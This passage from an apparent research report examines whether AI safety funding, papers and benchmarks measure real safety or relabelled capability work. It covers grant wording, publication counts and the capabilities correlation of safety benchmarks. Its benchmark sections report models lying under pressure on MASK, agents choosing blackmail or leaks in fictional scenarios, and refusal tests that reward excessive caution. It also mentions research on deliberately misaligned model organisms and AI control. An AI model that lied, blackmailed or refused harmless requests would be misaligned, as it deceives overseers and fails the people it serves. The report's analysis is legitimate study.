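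The *BMJ* researchers' second analysis avoids this problem. They compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants and found that diversity-related words disappeared at ten times the rate of control words. Because the grants were the same in both years, a change in the mix of grants can't explain the difference. If scientists had only been editing for style, they should have cut the control words about as often.

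These pairs meet the first condition for a finding of relabelling, that one project has two descriptions, and make it very plausible that they meet the third, that funding caused the change. They don't show that the work stayed the same, though in one case it evidently did. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* reports an NIH officer's account of a proposal on hot weather and kidney disease that mentioned climate change only as background. The officer had the applicants remove the phrase to avoid delays.

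The Journal also found scientists who had gone beyond rewording and shifted the focus of studies that originally centred on minority groups. R&D World cites a report in *Science* that health department staff recommended adding genetic influences to a depression study in its fourth year. Guidance described in NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'* excludes some research on health disparities by subject. It gives poverty and employment as examples of causes outside the agency's remit, so new wording wouldn't make a study of poverty eligible. Officials deny that the NIH has a list of banned words.

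The old counts may also have been inflated. A researcher who studies gaps in medical care told NPR (2025) that the NIH used to require every grant to discuss equity and disparities. If so, many grants in 2023 contained those words without being about the subject. Some of the later fall would then reflect the removal of required sentences, and the fall would overstate how much equity research had disappeared.

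### Why a word count falls

A count of grants that use a phrase depends on three quantities:

*grants with the phrase = applications on the subject × share funded × share of those that use the phrase*

Grist's count fell to about 17 percent of its earlier level, and very different combinations of causes could explain the drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that climate applications fell to 80 percent of their old level and the share funded fell by half. The share of climate grants containing the phrase would then be about 42 percent of what it was, and self-censorship would explain much of the drop. If applications instead fell to 60 percent of their old level and the share funded fell to 30 percent of its old level, the share of climate grants containing the phrase would have barely changed.

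There is some evidence for each cause. Grist reports that NSF staff approved fewer climate grants, and The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets* describes a much broader fall in funding. If the number of awards had also halved across all subjects, that alone would have cut 889 to about 445. Researchers also had fewer places to apply, since NSF lost 60 programmes, according to Hiar (2025) in *NSF chief said climate research would continue. Now he's gone*. Some looked elsewhere for money, including Dana Fisher of American University, who found private funding for her research on climate communication.

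| Cause | Data that would isolate it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer awards | Decisions on every application on the subject, including rejected ones | Grist's report that NSF staff approved fewer climate grants |
| Fewer applications | Submissions on the subject, whatever words they use | Hiar's report of closed programmes |
| Changed wording | Earlier and later versions of the same project | The 1,967 pairs of NIH abstracts |

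Budget totals are a poor substitute for the first kind of data. Kim (2026), in *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped*, reports that the NIH's overall budget appears little changed despite deeper disruption to its grants.

Paired abstracts also miss some changes, because they capture edits only to existing grants. A scientist who leaves a word out of a new proposal creates no earlier version to compare. Arghavan Salles, a Stanford surgeon who studies gender equity, said in the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026) that it was no longer possible to describe this research accurately, because the necessary words would trigger a flag. Detecting such omissions would require the researcher's older proposals, which universities often keep, or the papers that came out of the new grant.

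The first two rows of the table require a way to recognise climate research that never mentions climate. Qian and colleagues' measure of meaning might help, because a general rewrite hardly changed its results. An investigator could look for 2025 grants that are close in meaning to the climate grants of 2023 but don't mention climate, then have specialists read a sample. The measure would first have to pass a harder test, on abstracts rewritten specifically to avoid the word.

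Officials can also search by meaning. *US keywords*, a website that compiles the government's lists of flagged terms, reports that cost-cutting staff asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants related to DEI, and that a federal court later declared the mass cancellation of those grants unlawful. Such a search can catch a project even after researchers have changed every forbidden word, but a one-line question to a chatbot will also produce false alarms.

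Counting AI grants that mention "safety" involves the same three unknowns. The American evidence on wording may also overstate how readily AI researchers relabel their work, because many of the American scientists stood to lose a grant they already had, and with it their staff's salaries. A group that ignores a new safety call misses out on extra money but loses none of its existing funding.

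## What publication records show about who funds which safety work

Published papers are easier to count than grant applications, which funders mostly keep confidential. Papers list their authors' employers and often acknowledge a funder. Counting them gives a fair idea of who publishes on which safety topics, but is much less useful for explaining why they work on those topics.

### Company money in the acknowledgements

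One detailed count of company funding covers AI in general, not just safety. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas took funders' names from Scopus, a publication database that extracts them mainly from acknowledgements. They classified the most common funders by hand, counting any that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, and used software to match rarer names to the companies they had identified.

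By this measure, companies funded 0.6 percent of papers in 1998, 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. The true shares are probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder. The database also didn't cover NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas think the fall after 2020 may mean companies had begun publishing elsewhere, such as on their own websites.

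Gnewuch and Ruas report that the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funder. They also report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had high impact, against 4 and 2 percent in the other groups, but this comparison is less reliable because the citation threshold for high impact differed between groups. The percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The industry group's index was 570, meaning that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each, while a paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893 citations to count as high impact. Larger groups tend to have higher thresholds even if their papers are equally good, and the industry group was the smallest.

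Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but the same gap was even larger for the other two groups, so this result doesn't support the "greater insularity" in the study's title. The medians are better evidence of a difference, though they don't show that company money makes a paper more influential, since companies may fund researchers who are already widely cited.

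### Why funding and affiliation disagree

Most other studies measure company influence by where authors work, which can give a very different result. A company's own researchers seldom need a grant from it, so their papers may fall into the group with no recorded funder. A count by affiliation would include those papers but miss a paper by a professor with a company grant. Both methods can miss a university group that used free computing or model credits, because its members work for the university and may not list the gift as funding. The compute grants described earlier could therefore have a large effect on safety research that barely shows up in either count.

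The share of papers credited to industry also depends on how joint papers are counted. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 80 percent of papers written jointly by companies and universities have a first author from a university. Counting by first author therefore credits most of these papers to universities, but all of them count as industry papers if one company author is enough.

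The broadest measure counts any financial tie between an author and a large technology company. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that found such a tie in 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals. Their own figure of 9 percent covers different papers, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Funding is the more relevant measure for relabelling, because researchers funded by a company may have had to persuade it to support their project.

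### What companies published on safety

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took papers from the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety keywords in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then assigned each paper to one of eleven categories.

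Of the 80 papers, 69 fell into four categories: 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 about interpretability, ten about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. The largest category also has the clearest commercial use. Training models on people's ratings began as a safety technique, and it made chatbots much more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. They identified three areas with few papers and weak incentives:

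- **Model organisms of misalignment** are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them. There was one paper. A company might fear bad publicity, new regulation, or legal liability for a danger it had demonstrated itself.
- **Multi-agent safety** concerns harm from interactions between AI systems. There were no papers. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say which company is to blame.
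- **Safety by design** looks for new kinds of AI that are safe from the start, for example because developers can prove how they will behave. There were two papers. Such work may take many years to pay off.

They expected these areas to progress slowly without funding from governments, philanthropies or universities. They also found no papers on control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, but thought companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked.

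In a reply to Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the mapping, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the mapping had missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. Delaney answered that the missing papers didn't have the right keywords in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website. The mapping included Anthropic's informal research updates, because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but not similar blog posts from Google DeepMind.

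Finding more interpretability papers would not change the conclusion that companies published a lot on interpretability. Missed papers matter more for the small counts, because adding two or three could make an empty category look active. Delaney and colleagues mention Google DeepMind research on cooperation between AI systems that fell outside their search.

### Companies and universities compared

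Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, added universities to the comparison. They examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

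Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Whether this means companies neglect safety depends partly on the disputed definition of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count bias research as safety research, but most of it would not count under the Catastrophic Conception.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords on risks that arise once people use a model. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with these risks. Universities published about 2.3 generative AI papers for every company paper overall, but the ratio varied by topic. On misinformation, universities published 53 papers and companies published eight, a ratio of 6.6 to one. On hallucinations and factual or coding errors, the counts were nearly even, with 28 from universities and 24 from companies.

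Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts catastrophic risk first. The commercial explanation fits the figures on errors well, since customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. It fits the figures on persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour less well, because companies published six papers on these subjects and universities 16, which is close to the overall ratio. All these numbers are small, and many of the papers counted were not safety research.

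### Whether the gaps have closed

Two newer sources give a partial update on the areas that Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is mainly about how rarely safety research addresses racism, but it also counts papers by topic. Language models sorted the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as safety research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists funders, approximate staff numbers and recent work for dozens of research agendas, but its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the agendas, paid for the review.

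| Area | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 (Delaney and colleagues) | Conference papers, 2020–2025 (Silva) | Company involvement in 2025 (Arb Research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | 3 | Anthropic and OpenAI published related studies |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 | Google DeepMind is among the funders |
| Safety by design | 2 | 37 on agent foundations, one part of this area | No AI company among the funders of two main agendas |
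| Control | 0 | 2 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are all active |

Companies have moved into model organisms. Arb Research lists an Anthropic study that tested lie detectors on a range of dishonest models. It also lists OpenAI research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Delaney and colleagues had doubted that companies in general would find this research attractive, though they thought Anthropic might continue with it, and this prediction has held up less well than the one they made about control.

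The gap in multi-agent safety has narrowed, but the field is still small. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 15 people work on tools for it and about ten on theory. Safety by design still depends on other funders, including philanthropies and ARIA, a British government research agency. Delaney and colleagues say ARIA committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

Silva's conference counts leave out preprints and blog posts, so they can make a young area look smaller than it is. Silva found two control papers in six years, while Arb Research lists 22 pieces of control research in its 2025 review. Silva also didn't separate papers by employer or funder, so the 19 papers on multi-agent safety could have come from companies, universities or both.

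### Computing power and closed models

By 2024, companies were producing 90 percent of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper argues that universities can't get computing power or proprietary data on comparable terms, and that there is already evidence that this affects what safety researchers investigate.

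Outside researchers with money can buy computing power, but often can't buy the access to data and models that developers have. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the developer sees users' conversations, internal incident reports and the data used for later training. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model, but usually can't inspect its internals. Companies also often require academic partners to get approval before publishing, and Thinking Machines requires it for some work under its grants.

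Outsiders might therefore choose questions they can answer with small, open models. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability suits universities for this reason, and because it produces publishable papers. Silva's results fit that idea. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 35 percent of the papers, while only 0.8 percent of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems.

But limited access can't be the whole explanation. In Silva's data, 4.8 percent of ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems, six times the share in safety. However, ethics researchers often study systems that are easier to examine than a chatbot, such as a hospital's algorithm for referring patients. Companies have all the data on their own models, yet they published a smaller share of papers on deployment risks than universities did. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies avoid publishing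 evidence that could hurt sales or be used against them in court. If so, giving outsiders the data would probably help research on deployment risks more than giving companies more money to do it.

Academics and companies also favour different safeguards for AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares academic papers with 21 agent systems already in use. Fifteen of the systems ask a person to approve actions as the agent works, whereas academics have tended to pursue full automation. Five recent papers explored ways to replace human judgement entirely with language models, but no company had put these methods into use. The paper attributes this difference to companies learning from deployment that human involvement is more reliable. Academic incentives may matter too, since an approval button is useful but hard to publish as a new method.

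These comparisons would be more convincing if they followed the same groups over time. If a university group switched from studying small open models to studying a company's user data soon after getting access, it had probably chosen its earlier topic because it lacked that access.

### What a paper leaves out

A company can publish heavily on a topic because it hires people who already study it, without redirecting anyone's research. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in the 2024 mapping, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

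Companies also choose which results to publish. Arb Research puts safety staff at under 5 percent of the workforce at each of five large AI companies, yet safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the company papers that Strauss and colleagues counted. The definitions and companies differ, but a company has good reason to publish safety research while keeping its best capabilities work secret, so paper counts could exaggerate how much of its effort goes into safety. For some safety topics, paper counts may understate the work, because a paper on defending a model can help people attack it and companies may therefore withhold it.

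The growing share of conference papers about safety is just as hard to interpret. Silva found that it rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, with a jump from 1.5 to 4 percent between 2023 and 2024. The US computing pilot can't explain much of that jump, since it announced its first awards only in May 2024. Earlier grants might explain part of it. The spread of chatbots might too, since it gave researchers more to study and worry about.

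Relabelling could also explain some of the growth, because Silva's models classified papers by their titles and abstracts. The models put research on robustness and uncertainty in ordinary systems into a separate reliability category. The university group's work on a coding agent that predicts its own failures, discussed earlier, would probably have gone in that category under its original description. If the group rewrote the abstract around human oversight of autonomous agents, the same experiments could count as safety research. The published paper would contain only the new description, and the old one might remain only in a grant application.

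## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or capability?

Many safety papers test models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If scores on a safety benchmark depend mostly on how capable a model is, a team can report safety progress just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow models' general capability.

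### How the method works

Ren and colleagues call their measure the capabilities correlation. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They standardised each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores didn't count for more than the others.
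3. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the columns that varies most from model to model. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, reversing the safety score where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

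A reader asked in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the same group, why they hadn't just averaged the capability tests. A co-author answered that the principal component gives more weight to tests that separate the models well, but suspected averaging would give very similar results.

A Spearman correlation runs from −1, when two rankings are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. If no models tie, the formula is:

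*correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. In this invented example, five models take two safety benchmarks, and rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark A | d² for A | Rank on benchmark B | d² for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
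| Third | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

The correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 for benchmark A and 1 − 84/120 = 0.3 for benchmark B. Ranking the models by capability therefore predicts their order on A almost perfectly, but does little better than guessing on B. Five models are too few for firm conclusions, though, because random safety ranks would produce a correlation of at least 0.3 about a third of the time.

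Ren and colleagues used 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The first principal component captured 78.3 percent of the variance in capability scores among the base models and 70.8 percent among the chat models, so a single number summarised most of the differences in capability scores within each group.

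### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90 percent, and call anything below 40 percent low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Useful for research on supervising advanced models | 88.8% |
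| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
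| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues compared each safety benchmark with a score built from all twelve capability tests. The capability tests' own correlations with that score average 83 percent, partly because each test contributes to it. This may be a better standard for comparison than the tests' average correlation with one another, 67.5 percent, because the combined score is less noisy than a single test. By this stricter standard, QuALITY still looks like a capability test and MT-Bench comes close, while Chatbot Arena is about level with the capability test that correlates least with the score, a mathematics test at 61.5 percent.

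Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models. The correlation between the two was 91.6 percent for QuALITY and 83.1 percent for TruthfulQA. A group with a large compute grant could probably raise its score on either benchmark by training a bigger model. If its funder judged safety research by those scores, the group could report success without exaggerating.

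A benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to its correlation with capability. ANLI and HarmBench both test robustness against adversaries. ANLI uses questions that people chose because they fooled the models of several years ago, and its correlation is 81.5 percent. HarmBench runs attacks designed to get harmful answers, and its correlations are negative. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading wording to ordinary language questions. Its correlation was 65.5 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for the ordinary questions, so the changes barely altered what the test measures.

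More capable models get worse safety scores on WMDP, so Ren and colleagues don't consider it prone to safetywashing. But its scores have a correlation of −87.5 percent with general ability, which means WMDP ranks models by ability about as well as QuALITY does, in reverse order. That is reasonable for a test of dangerous knowledge, though it also means a developer could get an excellent safety score by releasing a weak model.

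### Two explanations for a high correlation

A high correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capability can mean that the benchmark measures capability instead of the safety property it is named after. It can also mean that the property is real and improves as models become more capable.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, may be an example of the second kind. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model misbehaved in 18.5 percent of cases, the middle one in 14.3 percent and the largest in 12.5 percent. If that pattern held across many models, the benchmark would have a high capabilities correlation but would still measure behaviour that matters for safety.

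In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues argue that problems which shrink as models improve can be left to capabilities researchers, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. This is sensible advice for a funder that has a limited budget and worries mainly about future models. It is less convincing for problems in models already in use, because companies will keep using small models, which are cheap, and a 12.5 percent rate of misbehaviour is still high. The advice also assumes that the benchmark measures the intended property, which the post acknowledges may not be true.

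Developers have treated TruthfulQA scores as evidence of honesty, but a model can score well just by knowing more facts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates honesty from factual knowledge. They put a model under pressure to say something false, then asked it neutral questions to find out what it believed. They counted a lie when the model contradicted its own belief, so a model that sincerely repeated a mistake was inaccurate but honest.

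Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. A developer that measured honesty by accuracy would therefore have reported progress while its models may have been getting less honest. Researchers did need a different test, as the high correlation for TruthfulQA had indicated.

### What one technique does

A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any particular safety technique. Suppose the five models in the worked example scored 40, 55, 50, 70 and 80 on benchmark A. A team trains the weakest model with a new method that raises its safety score from 40 to 60 and leaves its capability score unchanged. The team has made the model safer by this measure without making it more capable, even though the benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability.

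Ren and colleagues considered requiring researchers to hold the model constant in this way, but concluded that such rules don't last. Early research on recognizing blurred or otherwise degraded images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will face pressure to raise their scores by any means, including making the model more capable. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for ability.

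That is a good reason to avoid such benchmarks in a public ranking of models, but not to reject a paper that held the model constant. A funder can identify such a paper by checking whether it compares versions of one model and reports general ability before and after the change.

The Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores, because it uses only ranks. Five models that scored 50.1, 50.3, 50.2, 50.4 and 50.5 would have the same correlation of 0.9, but no company could advertise a gain of 0.4 points as a breakthrough. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* suggested reporting how much scores vary between models. The co-author agreed that this would explain more clearly why some highly correlated benchmarks aren't open to safetywashing. If bigger models score only slightly higher, a technique that raises the score by ten points will stand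 out.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. The commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* who had asked about averages pointed out that this could produce a high correlation between capability and safety scores even if capability didn't improve safety. The co-author accepted that the correlation isn't causal and depends on which models and capability tests researchers choose.

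Release date could have a large effect. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard that covered academic tests and tests of paid professional work, but not safety. On the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance, so one capability score still describes recent models well. But release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. An investigator who finds that a safety benchmark correlates with capability should therefore check whether release date explains the correlation.

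Safety training can greatly change how scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2 percent with capability among base models but −31.4 percent among chat models, probably because chat models have learned to refuse. On ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was positive for base models and negative for chat models.

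Developers could make a benchmark look independent of capability by including a few weak models with a lot of safety training among those they test. In the five-model example, replacing the weakest model with its safer version lowers the correlation for benchmark A from 0.9 to 0.6. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark, but readers will also need the list of models used to calculate it.

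The 26 chat models also provide fewer than 26 independent data points, because eight are different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5. Even with 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation of about 39 percent or more, positive or negative, one time in twenty, so the true correlation for CrowS-Pairs, measured at 28.5 percent, could easily be zero.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correlation found in a small group of models can be misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's behaviour are safe. In their first nine models, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

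Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same company, which removes some of the differences in how developers train their models. For six developers with at least four models each, they measured how capability correlated with resisting jailbreaks and with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged near zero. Models of similar ability from different companies often had quite different safety scores. The averages are imprecise because there were so few models per company, but the results suggest that developers' choices matter a good deal.

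### Results from newer models

The largest successor to the 2024 paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), reaches a similar overall conclusion. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly, rather than building one capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour generally correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later.

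Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This is less reassuring than the results of Ren and colleagues, who had judged most bias benchmarks safe from safetywashing. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may say John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a company could present better reasoning as reduced bias.

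Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks scored the same way, such as by multiple choice or by another model, tended to rank models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things. This may have inflated some of the 2024 correlations, since most of the twelve capability tests were multiple choice. TruthfulQA's 81.2 percent came from its multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and a grader judged only whether these were true, the correlation was 32.8 percent. It rose to 72.9 percent when the grader also required answers to be informative. Format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench uses written answers and also has a high correlation.

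In later tests, greater accuracy still did not reliably come with greater honesty. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), larger open models were usually more accurate but not consistently more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less honest with extended reasoning on than with it off. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation for Dutch government use, ranked GPT-5 highest for factual accuracy and lowest for honesty.

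Other measures of behaviour are also weakly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models take unsafe actions and found little relation to their Chatbot Arena ratings. Two highly rated models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, behaved very differently. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in people's everyday lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

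Together with *AM-Bench*, these results don't support a general rule about whether more capable models behave better. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, more capable models from 2024 and 2025 were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking, whereas in the GPT-5.4 family the smallest model behaved worst. Both the scenarios and the safety training differ. Anyone using a capabilities correlation in 2026 would need to recalculate it on current models.

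### When a low correlation hides a poor test

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. Real benchmarks have subtler faults, including scoring rules that rate a model as safe because it is weak.

AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models, and the safest by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest. The score alone doesn't show whether it refused most of the tasks or tried them and failed.

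MASK has a milder form of this problem. It doesn't count a response as a lie if the model has no consistent belief or evades the question. Weaker models may have fewer stable beliefs to contradict, which could explain part of the negative correlation between compute and honesty.

Refusal tests can reward excessive caution. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. A team could therefore raise its refusal score by making a model less useful, and a low correlation between refusal scores and capabilities wouldn't reveal this.

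R-Judge's main score has a similar flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, because slightly more than half of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

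Even a sound scoring rule may have little to do with harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only known risks that the designers had specified in advance, and 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, so on the rest, a model that helps build a bomb can get the same score as one that helps write a rude joke.

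### Measures and motives

The capabilities correlation is evidence about a benchmark, not about a researcher's motives or funding. Ren and colleagues call misleading claims of progress "safetywashing" whether or not anyone meant to mislead, although other writers reserve the word for deliberate publicity.

A sincere safety researcher may use a benchmark that correlates highly with capability because reviewers expect it. A team that relabels an old capabilities project could pass a correlation check by adding a jailbreak test that correlates weakly with capability. The correlation can flag a benchmark for closer inspection in an audit, but it meets none of the three conditions for a finding of relabelling.

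It can also be unfair to judge a researcher's past choice of benchmark by its recent correlation with capability. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it because they repeated more of the misconceptions in their training data. Researchers who adopted it at that time had evidence that scaling alone would not solve the problem. The trend later reversed with even larger models, and the benchmark came to reward general ability.

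## Disputed cases in AI research

People who accuse AI researchers of relabelling their work usually cite particular papers, grants or institutions. Many of these disputes happen on internet forums, where critics, grantmakers and colleagues of the accused reply to one another directly. The usual accusation there is "safetywashing", and some disputes last longer because people mean different things by the word.

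### Where "safetywashing" came from

The word "safetywashing" caught on among AI safety researchers after a 2022 forum post, although one reader remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. The post modelled the word on "greenwashing", and first gave the example of an oil company that spends little on a small butterfly reserve and a fortune on advertising it. Its AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate other software and described this as the safest way to reach general intelligence. The post's author understood that the company expected to learn people's preferences from their feedback. The author guessed that the project would make AI more dangerous, but had not talked to anyone there and knew its plans only from its website.

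The post used the word for more than deliberate deceit. Many hotels put up signs asking guests to reuse their towels. The author thought that the signs probably did a little good and that some of the people behind them cared about the environment, but that hotels might care less if water were cheaper. The author expected something similar in AI alignment, because the field attracts more money and attention every year, which gives people more reason to make their projects look relevant to it.

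People now use the word in at least three ways:

| Meaning | Must someone intend to mislead? | Evidence that would support the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity without substance | Disputed | A company advertises safety but gives it few staff and little say in decisions |
| Mislabelled measures | No | Scores on a "safety" test rise with general ability |
| Research bent by incentives | No | Researchers' topics and errors keep favouring their employer, more than those of similar researchers elsewhere |

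A second forum post, from about the same time as the first, explained the publicity meaning. A company might choose whichever kind of safety research suits it, or show off a safety team in interviews while giving the team little power. One reader objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the right approach to AI safety is. The reader feared that people would use the word against anyone who disagreed with them about safety. For example, a researcher who thinks human extinction is far-fetched may work on biased software and sincerely call that work AI safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would agree with the label.

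In 2024 Ren and colleagues applied the term "safetywashing" to safety benchmarks that mostly measure general ability. Others have since accused governments of it. One forum writer applied the term to the February 2025 Paris AI summit, whose closing statement covered safety in a single paragraph and linked it to public trust.

The 2022 post also set off an argument about a proposed remedy, Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire for any paper that claims to reduce existential risk from AI. One reader compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students rush through before a deadline, and expected it to make researchers talk about safety when they had nothing to say about it. The reader cited as an example a forecasting paper whose questionnaire answers described how better forecasts could help leaders in a turbulent world. The reader had spent two years on AI forecasting before deciding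 that it hardly mattered for alignment.

A colleague of Hendrycks replied that without the form, researchers would make the same claims to funders in conversation, and critics would have nothing in writing to attack. The colleague wanted the form only for papers that seek safety money or claim to be about safety. The defence seems fair, because a weak written argument can at least be compared with what the same team wrote for another reader, and showing that the team relabelled its work requires that comparison.

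### The Anthropic Fellows papers

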